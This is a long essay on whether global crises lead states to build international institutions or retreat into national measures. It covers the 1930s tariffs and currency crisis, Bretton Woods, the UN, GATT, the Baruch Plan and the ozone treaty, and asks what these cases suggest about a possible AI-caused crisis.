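# Whether Global Crises Build International Institutions or Drive States Apart

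## The two patterns and how to recognise them

Global crises have sometimes led governments to build institutions together and sometimes to shut each other out. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The UN Environment Programme's *The Montreal Protocol* describes it as one of the rare treaties that every state has ratified. When COVID-19 spread in spring 2020, many governments restricted exports instead. The World Trade Organization's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports by 23 April, mostly of medical supplies such as masks and ventilators. Both dangers crossed borders, and no government could remove either alone. Comparing such cases may show what pushes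 governments one way or the other, and which way they would go in a serious crisis caused by artificial intelligence.

### What counts as a crisis

In *COVID-19 and the Politics of Crisis* (2020), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy calls a situation a crisis if it could seriously hurt a country's people or the values they hold most basic, and if political leaders have to respond quickly and under uncertainty. He adapted this definition from the International Crisis Behavior project, a dataset of confrontations between states, which also requires a raised chance of military hostilities. Lipscy drops that condition, so his definition also covers pandemics, bank panics and nuclear accidents. A crisis is global when it puts many countries in this position at once.

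Threat, uncertainty and time pressure change how governments decide. In ordinary trade politics, firms and voters know roughly what they want, and lobbies and legislatures fight over policy. In early 2020, parents could not tell whether closing schools was in their interest. Leaders had to act before anyone had worked this out, so they relied on task forces and emergency orders that bypassed the usual institutions. A crisis therefore gives leaders unusual freedom, which they can use to sign a treaty or close a border. However, Lipscy notes that after the same shock, some countries make sweeping changes while others cling to what they had.

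These features also come in degrees. Financial crises recur often enough in Mexico and Argentina that they may cause less alarm there than a first one would. Climate change carries a large threat and much uncertainty, but its worst effects are not immediate, so campaigners have to create time pressure by setting deadlines. In its urgency, ozone depletion looks more like climate change than like a pandemic. Negotiators in 1987 had months to argue over a text, while health ministers in March 2020 had days to find masks. This difference is one possible explanation for the contrast between the two cases, and a reason to be cautious about treating the ozone treaty as a model for faster emergencies.

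### The tests

The same tests apply to every case. Institution-building has taken place if states accept new binding duties, set up a standing organisation, pay into a shared fund, or agree to let others monitor what they do. Any one of these is enough, though an agreement with all four is stronger than one with only a standing organisation.

Declarations do not count as institution-building. On 30 March 2020, trade ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, stated that emergency trade measures must be "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary". The advice was sensible, but it created no new duty, body, fund or means of checking compliance, and the ministers let each government decide whether a measure was necessary.

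National retrenchment has happened if governments restrict exports, close borders, issue unilateral guarantees or withdraw from joint commitments. A unilateral guarantee is a promise that protects a country's own people or firms but does some harm to its neighbours. For example, if one government guarantees every deposit in its own banks, savers have a reason to move their money out of banks in neighbouring countries.

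A measure can count as retrenchment without breaking any rule. The test is whether governments limited exchange with others to protect themselves, and in an emergency they often have a legal right to do so. The main WTO rule on such measures forbids most export bans and quotas, but it exempts those that a member applies temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of food or other essential products. The rule does not cover export taxes, and neither does the term "export restriction", which covers bans, quotas and licences.

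Retrenchment is also easy to undercount from official notices, because governments tend not to report it. The WTO secretariat cites an analysis of the 2007 to 2012 food price spikes by Japan, Switzerland and three other WTO members, which found 251 measures restricting food exports but only eight notifications under the WTO's agriculture rules. Their list includes export taxes, so it is somewhat broader than the definition above.

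### Three dates instead of one

The timing of an assessment matters nearly as much as its criteria, so each case gets three verdicts, one for the first weeks, one after two years and one after a decade.

The food measures show why. On the same members' figures, the restrictions of the crisis years lasted 539 days on average, about a year and a half. An observer in the first weeks would have seen a wave of retrenchment, much of which was gone two years later. But the members also claim that 88 of the 251 measures were still in place after the shortage had ended. Some emergency measures do become ordinary policy, and observers can identify them only by checking late.

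Political effects can take longer still. In *Challenges to Scholarship and Policy During Crises* (Davies, De Alba-Ulloa and colleagues), the political scientist Helen Milner recalls that many scholars saw little political change shortly after the 2008 financial crisis. Ten years on, centrist parties in developed countries had lost votes and right-wing populism had grown. Milner adds that it is hard to establish that the crisis caused this, and the same caveat applies to every ten-year verdict. Later results matter more but are harder to attribute to the original event. Only the earliest verdict is possible so far for the AI incidents of 2026.

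A single crisis can also fit both patterns, depending on which policy is examined and when. The Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 is a domestic example. According to Lipscy, it exposed the cosy ties between Japan's nuclear regulators and its utilities, which led the country to create an independent regulator. The disaster also discredited the governing party, whose rivals returned to power and reversed its plans to move away from nuclear energy.

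### Public goods, rival goods and two games

Economists distinguish public goods from rival goods. A public good benefits everyone once it exists, and using it does not deplete it. An intact ozone layer is the standard example, because Norway's protection from ultraviolet light takes nothing away from Chile's. When someone uses a rival good, such as a ventilator or a vaccine dose during a shortage, less is left for others.

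States can fail to cooperate over public goods, and they need not fight over rival ones. Because everyone enjoys a public good whether or not they helped to pay for it, each country has a reason to let the others pay. A rival good causes conflict only while it is scarce, so a large enough rise in production ends the problem. Most crises also involve both kinds of good at once. In 2020 masks were rival, but control of the disease was closer to a public good because, as the WTO secretariat pointed out, a virus that some countries cannot contain will spread back to the rest, including those that kept their masks at home.

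Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this situation. Suppose countries A and B each make medical supplies that the other needs, and each must decide whether to keep exporting or restrict exports without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome for A and the second is the outcome for B. Higher numbers are better, and all are invented for illustration.

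**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B exports | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **A exports** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A restricts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B exports, A gets 3 by exporting too and 4 by restricting, since it then keeps its own supplies and receives B's as well. If B restricts, A gets 1 by exporting and 2 by restricting. So A does better by restricting whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both restrict and get 2, when they could have had 3 by exporting. Trust does not help, because A would restrict even if it were certain that B would export. Getting both to export requires changing the payoffs, for instance with penalties, or with the prospect of many future dealings in which a country that restricts today would be punished later.

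**Assurance game**

| | B exports | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **A exports** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A restricts** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change in the ranking of outcomes is that each country now does best when both export, perhaps because A's factories depend on parts that B can only make with materials from A. Each country should therefore export if it expects the other to export, and restrict if it expects the other to restrict. Mutual exports and mutual restrictions are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country believes about the other.

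The scores determine how confident A must be that B will export before exporting is the better choice. Let *p* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will export. Exporting then gives A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and restricting gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so exporting is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only exporter scored 0 instead of 1, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure. When people will die if ventilators run out, the confidence required can be very high, and a government may restrict exports even though it would much prefer that nobody did.

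The bans of spring 2020 do not by themselves show which game governments were playing, because in both tables the best reply to a restriction is another restriction. Either game would therefore produce the "domino effect" that the WTO secretariat warned of, in which one country's restriction pushes other exporters to follow. The games lead to different behaviour only when a government has good reason to believe that its partners will stay open. It then keeps exporting in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it restricts exports to take advantage of their openness.

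Assurance games and prisoner's dilemmas need different remedies. Monitoring alone can solve an assurance game, because it gives states confidence that others will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, monitoring is useful mainly as a basis for penalties. The 1987 ozone treaty has provisions of both sorts. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list of article headings for *The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* includes data reporting and control of trade with countries outside the treaty. The trade controls make staying outside more expensive.

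Both models simplify a great deal by assuming that each state is a single player with fixed preferences and knows its own payoffs. According to Lipscy, states lose that knowledge in a new crisis. A government that does not know how long a shortage will last, or whether its factories can run without imported parts, may not know which of the two tables describes its situation.

### Policy windows

The games don't explain timing or where proposals come from. To explain these, scholars often turn to the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that catch attention, solutions that specialists develop, and politics, meaning whether those in power have the motive and opportunity to act. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that major change happens when the three come together in a short "window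 of opportunity", and that most windows close before anyone uses them. A dramatic event can open one, but attention tends to last only if the event confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Because attention shifts faster than solutions can be drafted, solutions usually have to exist beforehand, and their advocates wait for a problem to attach them to. Kingdon was writing about the US federal government. A treaty is much harder, because the window has to be open in several capitals at about the same time. Cairney and Zahariadis also take seriously the complaint that Kingdon's model is a flexible metaphor and hard to test. Once a measure has passed, anyone can claim that a window must have been open. It is safer to ask what was knowable at the time, such as whether a draft existed and who would have had to approve it.

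### Two limits on the comparison

Crises that produced institutions are easier to remember than crises that did not, because events such as the founding of the United Nations get more books and commemorations than failed conferences do. A list of famous crises will therefore make crises look more likely to produce institutions than they are.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) made the size of this problem clearer by looking at 85 countries instead of the famous cases. It compared the floods, storms and other disasters each country suffered in 2007–2011 with changes in its policies for reducing disaster risk up to 2015. About three-quarters of the countries reported better policies over the period, so a researcher who studied only countries with a recent disaster would have found plenty of reform and probably credited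 the disaster. But countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less.

Chile and Japan are both rich countries, and each had an unusually severe period by its own standards. But Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study, while Japan reported almost none. A case study of Chile alone would suggest that disasters produce reform.

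The study is limited as evidence here because governments graded their own progress, on a scale from 1 to 5, and because the policies were national, so the result does not transfer directly to treaties and international bodies. It is still a serious warning. Including failures, such as the export bans of 2020, corrects part of the problem but still leaves out crises that had no visible effect in either direction. Comparing well-known cases can suggest which conditions went with which pattern, but it cannot show how often a crisis leads to an institution.

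The other limit is that an institution founded after a crisis may already have been under way before it. The Montreal Protocol had a parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which governments adopted on 22 March 1985, two and a half years earlier. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* defines its secretariat as the secretariat of that convention, so on a strict reading the standing organisation was not new in 1987. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dates the fund that helps developing countries comply to 1991. The whole structure therefore took at least six years to build, so crediting it to one dramatic moment would be misleading.

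A crisis may still have mattered even if the plan predates it. If Kingdon is right, almost any successful reform will have an earlier plan behind it, so it is more useful to compare that plan with the agreement reached after the crisis. The crisis probably contributed if the draft had been stuck for years and then passed with stronger duties, but it had very little effect if governments were about to sign the same text anyway.

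## From the tariffs of the 1930s to the institutions of the 1940s

Governments responded in opposite ways to the Great Depression and the Second World War. During the Depression they raised tariffs, rationed foreign currency and let a conference of 65 countries collapse. During and just after the war, many of the same governments founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the United Nations, and signed a trade agreement whose rules the World Trade Organization still applies. Franklin Roosevelt, who had helped cause the conference's failure in 1933, was still president when American officials planned the postwar institutions.

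### The Smoot-Hawley tariff

The Smoot-Hawley tariff, the best-known trade barrier of the Depression, began as a response to earlier problems in American farming. A US House committee began hearings on the bill in January 1929, months before the stock market crash. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) explains that American farmers had borrowed heavily to expand while the First World War depressed European harvests, and that crop prices fell once European farmers recovered. Herbert Hoover promised the farmers protection in the 1928 election. Congress then extended the bill to manufactured goods, with senators trading votes over individual rates, and Hoover signed it on 17 June 1930.

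Eichengreen and Irwin (2009) report in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* that the average tariff on dutiable imports rose from 40 to 47 percent, and that the House committee had settled the basic structure of the rates before the downturn began. Work on an institution that follows a crisis may have begun before it, and the same is evidently true of a trade barrier.

Historians disagree about how many countries retaliated. In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger wrote of more than forty, while Eichengreen and Irwin mention Canada and a handful of European states. Retaliation is hard to count because many countries had promised to give each trading partner the lowest tariff they gave anyone, which stopped them from openly singling out American goods. A government that raised its duty on cars might have been retaliating against the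 United States, or it might have wanted to protect its own car industry anyway.

Mitchener and colleagues avoided this problem by studying trade flows instead of stated motives. Using quarterly figures for 99 countries, they compared those that responded to the tariff with those that did not. Countries that retaliated cut their imports from the United States by about 30 percent relative to the others, and countries that lodged official protests cut theirs by 15 to 22 percent. In retaliating markets, the most important American exports, especially cars, fell by a further 33 percent, which suggests that governments targeted particular products. Canada, for example, raised its duty on eggs from 3 to 10 cents a dozen. American egg exports to Canada then fell from 919,543 dozen to 13,662 dozen, according to a Cato Institute review of Irwin's book on the tariff.

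Even so, the tariff did not bring down world trade by itself. In *The Price of Protection*, Mitchener and Pedemonte (2026) estimate that it caused 27 percent of the fall in American imports in its first year, which suggests that the slump caused most of it. Only six percent of Europe's exports went to the United States in 1928. But the tariff caused deep resentment abroad and helped undermine talks on a tariff truce in Europe.

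### How the crisis of 1931 closed markets

The wider collapse began with a bank failure and spread through the gold standard. Under that system, a central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed amount of gold, so it had to keep enough gold to honour the promise. If gold flowed out, the bank had to raise interest rates to attract it back, even when unemployment was high. After the First World War, the United States and France held about 60 percent of the gold. Gold was a rival good, so France could gain reserves only if another country lost them.

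In May 1931 Austria's largest bank, the Credit-Anstalt, failed, and the panic spread to Germany. The German government imposed exchange controls rather than devalue its currency, so officials decided who could buy foreign currency and for what. Germany owed war reparations in dollars of fixed gold value, which a cheaper mark would have made harder to pay, and Germans remembered the hyperinflation of the early 1920s. The controls froze British banks' loans to Germany, gold drained out of London, and in September Britain left the gold standard.

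As many as twenty countries followed Britain off gold. Their goods became cheaper abroad and gold flowed back to London, which put pressure on the countries that had stayed on gold. Twelve governments imposed exchange controls in September and October 1931 alone. France put a 15 percent surcharge on British goods, and the Netherlands, which had traditionally favoured free trade, raised its duties by a quarter. The League of Nations counted general tariff increases in 23 countries over the sixteen months from September 1931, and quotas, import bans or similar limits in 32.

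The volume of world trade fell by 25 percent between 1929 and 1933, and Eichengreen and Irwin cite an estimate that trade barriers caused somewhat less than half of the decline. Unlike in 2020, goods were plentiful, but governments lacked gold and customers.

### Who turned to protection, and why

Some governments barely restricted trade, and Eichengreen and Irwin tried to explain why. A country losing gold in 1931 could endure falling wages and prices until its exports became competitive again, restrict imports and payments, or leave the gold standard and let its currency fall. Governments that left gold could cut interest rates to revive their economies, so they had less need for tariffs. Those that stayed could not, and many used trade barriers as a poor substitute.

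The data broadly support this account. Across 40 countries, those that kept the gold value of their currencies tended to raise tariffs more between 1928 and 1935 than those that devalued. In a smaller group of 21, the change in imports between 1929 and 1935 followed this estimated relationship:

change in imports = −0.11 + 1.04 × (change in GDP) − 0.26 (if the country had exchange controls)

This implies that a country with the same output in both years imported about 11 percent less if it had no exchange controls and about 37 percent less if it had them.

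The same governments may have favoured both tariffs and the gold standard, in which case staying on gold need not have caused the tariffs. To check, Eichengreen and Irwin used two older facts about each country: whether it was an international financial centre, and how much inflation it had suffered during and after the First World War. Both affected its willingness to leave gold, and neither could have resulted from tariffs in the 1930s. The link between staying on gold and raising tariffs remained, although financial-centre status on its own may have been too weak a predictor to settle the matter.

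Britain left gold in September 1931 but still adopted a general tariff of 10 percent the following February. Eichengreen and Irwin admit that this is uncomfortable for their argument. They attribute the tariff mainly to politics, because the Conservatives, who had long wanted one, gained power during the crisis. Britain is a large exception, since many other countries depended on its market.

Several governments reopened trade once they had regained control of their monetary policy. The United States left the gold standard in April 1933, and the next year Congress authorised the president to negotiate lower tariffs. France devalued in September 1936 and cut its tariffs by 15 to 20 percent within a month.

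Eichengreen and Irwin think the best response would have been for all the central banks to expand the money supply together. A country that did so alone would lose gold to the others, but no country would if they all did it. That looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. Coordination still failed, because governments with different histories disagreed about what was wrong. A French official who feared inflation would not have seen mutual expansion as a good outcome.

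### The London conference of 1933

Governments tried to negotiate a way out at the World Economic Conference, which met in London from 12 June to 27 July 1933 (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1933, General, Volume I*). According to the encyclopedia entry *London Economic Conference of 1933*, the United States had offered in May to stabilise the main currencies temporarily to keep speculation from disrupting the talks. France refused and demanded a permanent arrangement. Central bankers were then negotiating a new temporary deal at the Bank of England, and thought they were close to agreement, when a message from the American president became public on 3 July.

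In *Wireless to the London Conference*, Roosevelt (1933) dismissed the deal as a "purely artificial and temporary experiment" that would help only a few countries. He argued that a nation's sound internal economy mattered more to its well-being than the exchange rate of its currency. The conference continued for another three weeks and ended without agreement on exchange rates or general tariff cuts.

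Many people blamed Roosevelt for the conference's failure, though *‘The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers’* (2008) says only that he "allegedly" doomed it. If Eichengreen and Irwin are right, there was also a case for his decision. Tying the dollar to other currencies again would have limited the monetary freedom that the United States had gained in April, and that freedom made it easier to lower tariffs in 1934. An international agreement can be worse than none if it commits its members to the wrong policy. But Roosevelt offered no alternative, and governments went on restricting trade.

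If the crisis began in summer 1931, states retrenched in its first weeks. Two years later they were still retrenching, more countries had joined them, and a conference had failed. After ten years the results were mixed. Much of the world was at war by summer 1941, and trade had not regained its earlier level before the fighting began, as Macmillan's *‘The establishment of a sound national economy’* notes. But British and American officials had begun to plan a replacement for the failed system.

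### Kindleberger's missing leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Kindleberger blamed the disaster on the lack of a country to stabilise the world economy. He argued that in a slump one country must keep its market open to goods that nobody else will buy, keep lending abroad when private investors stop, and provide emergency credit in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914, but by 1929 "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't", a line that Eichengreen and DeLong quote in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*.

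In this account, stability is a public good, and only a very large economy gains enough from it to pay for it alone. The events of 1931 fit this pattern quite well. Kindleberger recalled that the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, tried to arrange loans for Austria but was too new and too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the gold but, in his view, had not yet recognised their international responsibilities.

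The evidence on leadership calls for caution because it comes from only about three periods, which also differed in many other ways. Britain led before 1914, no country led between the wars, and the United States led after 1945. Eichengreen and Irwin's findings also raise the possibility that a leader would have used its money to prop up the gold standard. Emergency loans in 1931 might have spared Germany its exchange controls and Britain its devaluation, but they would have kept both countries bound by the gold standard, which was deepening their slumps. Leadership probably helps only if the leader roughly understands what is causing the crisis.

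In 1973 Kindleberger called international institutions with real authority the most attractive alternative to a dominant country, though perhaps the least likely.

### Wartime planning and Bretton Woods

Roosevelt and the British prime minister Winston Churchill set out broad postwar aims in the Atlantic Charter of August 1941, before the United States had entered the war. The charter was a declaration and created no obligations. Britain made a firmer commitment in February 1942, when it agreed to work towards ending discrimination in trade in return for American war supplies under the Lend-Lease programme. In practice, this opened its system of tariff preferences for the empire to negotiation.

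Meanwhile, the economist John Maynard Keynes, working at the British Treasury, designed a clearing union, a kind of world central bank at which countries with trade deficits could run large overdrafts. It would also have put pressure on countries with big surpluses to reduce them. At the US Treasury, Harry Dexter White designed a smaller fund that could lend only what its members had paid in. The plans differed because Britain expected to borrow and the United States expected to lend. After two years of argument, experts from the two countries and their allies published a joint statement in April 1944 that was much closer to White's plan.

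Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. They already had a draft, and they finished in three weeks. They agreed that each member of the new IMF would set a fixed value for its currency and change it substantially only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium". Members would also remove restrictions on payments for trade after a transition period. In return, they could borrow from a common pool of about $8.8 billion to get through a shortage of foreign currency. A second body, the World Bank, would lend for reconstruction and development. The agreement had binding duties, standing organisations, a shared fund and supervision of members' exchange rates, so it passes all four tests of institution-building.

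The rules addressed fairly directly the problem of 1931, when a country in trouble had to choose between a long slump and closing its market. Such a country could now borrow or, if necessary, devalue. It could also restrict flows of investment money, which made fixed exchange rates easier to defend. James Meade, a British economist who worked on wartime plans for trade, later concluded that free trade and permanently fixed exchange rates are incompatible, and Eichengreen and Irwin cite him in support of their own findings.

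The US Congress approved the agreements in July 1945 as ordinary legislation, by 345 votes to 18 in the House and 61 to 16 in the Senate. Britain's Parliament accepted them that December along with an American loan of $3.75 billion, which the country badly needed. The Soviet Union had taken part at Bretton Woods but never joined the IMF or the World Bank.

The Bretton Woods system took a long time to work as planned, and two years after the war an observer could reasonably have called it a disappointment. Britain's American loan required it to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars from July 1947, but so many did so that the government stopped the exchanges after about five weeks. The IMF and the World Bank were too small to rebuild Europe. The main help came from the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave about $13 billion, mostly in grants, from 1948. The major Western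 European currencies became freely exchangeable for trade only at the end of 1958.

### The UN Charter and the ghost of the League

The United Nations also began with a draft by a few powers. American officials had been planning a successor to the League since early in the war, and in autumn 1944 they negotiated an outline with Britain, the Soviet Union and China at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. Delegates from 50 countries revised it in San Francisco between April and June 1945. The Charter forbids members to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and it obliges them to carry out the Council's decisions. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto those decisions. Several smaller states objected to the veto, but the large powers made clear that there would be no organisation without it.

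The UN Charter took effect on 24 October 1945, after the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories had ratified it. American planners worried most about the vote in the US Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting.

| Date | Question before the Senate | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
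| 19 November 1919 | Versailles treaty, including the League, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 41% |
| 19 November 1919 | The same treaty without reservations | 38 | 53 | 42% |
| 19 March 1920 | The treaty with revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 58% |
| 28 July 1945 | UN Charter | 89 | 2 | 98% |

In March 1920 a clear majority of senators wanted to join the League of Nations on some terms, but the treaty fell seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. The main dispute was over Article 10 of the League's covenant, which committed members to defend one another's territory. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted a reservation under which only Congress could commit American forces. President Woodrow Wilson told Democrats to vote against the treaty with such reservations attached, and enough of them did to defeat it.

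Roosevelt involved the Senate more than Wilson had. Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace talks, but Roosevelt put Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on foreign affairs, on the delegation to San Francisco. The Senate had also endorsed the idea of an international organisation in a 1943 resolution, long before it saw a text.

Still, a change of opinion explains only part of the difference between the two votes. The Senate of 1945 was voting on a less demanding commitment than the one it had rejected in 1920. The United States could veto any Security Council order to use force, so the Charter met much of Lodge's objection.

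The veto also limited what the organisation could do. By 1955 the Soviet Union had used it dozens of times, and the UN force planned in the Charter did not exist. But the organisation had survived, and no major power had left it.

### The trade agreement that survived and the organisation that did not

American and British planners wanted a third economic body, the International Trade Organization (ITO), alongside the IMF and the World Bank. While negotiators worked on its charter, 23 countries decided to cut tariffs without waiting for it. They met in Geneva in 1947, bargained product by product, and signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) on 30 October. The agreement committed members to the lower tariffs, required them to extend those tariffs to one another, and banned most quotas. The ban had exceptions, including one for critical shortages that governments could still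 invoke for their export bans in 2020.

The United States joined without a Senate vote. President Harry Truman used the authority to negotiate tariff cuts that Congress had first granted in 1934 and renewed in 1945. The agreement was provisional, and members had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. It had no organisation of its own and borrowed its secretariat from the preparatory commission for the ITO. These apparent weaknesses let governments begin at once, with little change to their laws.

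The ITO's charter was far more ambitious. The version that 53 countries signed in Havana in March 1948 covered employment, cartels, foreign investment and agreements on raw materials as well as trade. Every new subject brought demands for exceptions. In the United States, protectionists disliked the charter because it would open the American market, while some business groups that favoured open trade thought it gave other governments too many excuses to keep their markets closed. Truman sent it to Congress in 1949, but neither chamber voted on it, and in December 1950 the administration said it would stop seeking approval. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States to approve the charter, so the organisation was never created.

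After ten years, GATT had therefore done much better than most people would have predicted in 1947. It remained a "provisional" agreement until 1995, when the World Trade Organization took over its rules. The comparison with the ITO suggests that a narrow agreement on powers a government already has can succeed where a better-designed one fails. But this is only one pair of cases, and the ITO also came up later, when the mood of 1945 had faded and Congress was concerned with the Cold War.

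### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb was a more dangerous problem, and it led to a bolder proposal. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to recommend ways of controlling atomic energy. A group of American experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, then wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They doubted that inspectors could reliably catch a government diverting uranium from power stations to bombs, because the two uses have so much in common. They proposed instead that an international authority own or manage the dangerous activities, starting with the mines. Verification would then be simpler, since any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would be a violation in itself.

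Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would destroy its bombs, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks, and then negotiate controls. Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs with no means of checking what Soviet scientists were doing.

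The commission approved a report based on the American plan at the end of December, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better diplomacy probably would not have saved the plan. Baruch's attack on the veto gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to refuse, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. But Joseph Stalin had already made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority, and his government would have found it hard to accept an authority with inspectors on Soviet soil on any terms. If this was an assurance game, the obstacle was trust. But Stalin may not have wanted mutual control at all, in which case the order of the steps mattered much less than it seemed to at the time.

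Eichengreen (2011), in *International Policy Coordination*, lists four circumstances in which economic cooperation is most likely: the issue is technical, institutions for handling it exist, the aim is to preserve an existing arrangement, and the countries are generally on good terms. The Baruch Plan had a technical core but met almost none of the other conditions. Bretton Woods had a wartime alliance and experts who understood one another, but it replaced the existing arrangement instead of preserving it. Good relations may have made up for that, and the alliance had largely broken down by the time the atomic talks began.

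### War, dominance or lessons

The shock of the war is the simplest explanation for the institutions of the 1940s, but it is incomplete. The war had killed tens of millions of people and discredited the old arrangements, so governments were ready to accept commitments that they would have refused in 1938. But the First World War was also a terrible shock, and the Senate rejected the League a little over a year after that war ended. The ITO and the Baruch Plan failed in the aftermath of the same war that produced the UN. A shock of this kind may make governments willing to consider new institutions, but it evidently doesn't determine which ones they accept. The record gives little reason to expect every sufficiently terrible crisis to produce institutions, whether or not it has a victor.

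The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a different explanation in *After Victory* (2001), which compares the settlements after the major wars since 1815. A state that wins such a war has more power than it will probably keep. Ikenberry argues that it often does better to bind itself, by accepting rules and giving weaker states a say, than to dominate them or withdraw. This reassures weaker states that it will neither bully nor abandon them, and in exchange they accept an order that suits the leading state and may outlast its advantage. He thinks democracies are better at this because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them.

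Much of what happened in the 1940s fits this explanation. The United States came out of the war with roughly half of the world's industrial production, and its allies needed its money. It got an IMF close to White's design, in which votes depended on contributions, but it also accepted rules on its own tariffs and currency. American officials drew up both the Bretton Woods agreements and the UN Charter hoping that the Soviet Union would join, so the Soviet threat, which is sometimes credited with holding the order together, cannot explain its origins.

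But American dominance also made new institutions depend on one legislature. The United States already had the strongest economy in 1920, when the Senate kept it out of the League. Congress later ended the ITO without voting on it. The United States was never more dominant than in 1946, when it had the only atomic bombs, but that gave Stalin a strong reason to want a bomb of his own. Ikenberry's bargain works best with weaker states that need something from the leader, and the Soviet government was not in that position.

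His argument is discouraging for a crisis without a victor, because nobody comes out of a pandemic or a bank panic with a sudden surplus of power to trade for consent. A country that was already strong could still offer that trade, as Kindleberger says Britain did to some extent before 1914, but the crisis would not have weakened its rivals or made them more willing to accept. The financial crisis of 2008 is an obvious test of this.

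The third explanation is that governments learned from the 1930s. The texts of the postwar agreements support it, since the IMF's rules on devaluation and GATT's ban on quotas were aimed at the practices of 1931. Some of the learning also came before the war, so neither the war nor the victory can have caused it. Congress authorised tariff negotiations in 1934, and in 1936 the United States, Britain and France promised to consult each other and avoid competitive devaluations. Eichengreen, in *International Policy Coordination in Historical Perspective*, uses the 1936 agreement as evidence of what policymakers had learned from earlier failures. But the lessons of the 1930s supported the ITO at least as strongly as GATT, and Congress still did not approve the ITO.

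This explanation is the most encouraging one for a crisis that leaves no victor, because governments can learn from a disaster that hurt all of them. But such learning is slow. Thirteen years passed between the bank failure in Vienna and the conference at Bretton Woods, and governments mostly made things worse in the first few years. They also had a previous failure to study, which governments facing a new kind of emergency may not have.

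Evidence from the 1940s can't fully separate these explanations, because the war, American dominance and the lessons of the Depression coincided. Looking back in 1988, even Kindleberger, who is known for the case for leadership, attributed the better outcome after 1945 to "the growth of economic knowledge", American leadership, or both.

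## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol did not follow a war, and no country came out of the negotiations with new power over the others, so it counts against the idea that states need a victor before they can build an institution. Governments had argued over the chemicals for years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. They signed the treaty two years after the discovery, but six months before scientists established the hole's cause. This timeline complicates the popular account, in which the discovery frightened governments into signing.

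### From the first warning to the Vienna Convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists developed around 1930 as safe cooling fluids for refrigerators. They aren't flammable or toxic, and manufacturers came to use them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and the cleaning of microchips. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine able to react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

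Researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer three years earlier. American consumers took the warning seriously and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries did the same. These changes cost little because a pump or a roll-on stick could replace most spray cans. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to freeze other uses of CFCs, industry blocked it, and the Reagan administration that took office in 1981 had little interest in reviving the idea.

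The twelve countries of the European Community were the main opponents of international controls. Their chemical companies exported CFCs, and company executives often sat on official delegations. Richard Benedick, who became the chief US negotiator in 1985, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that he had found a Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

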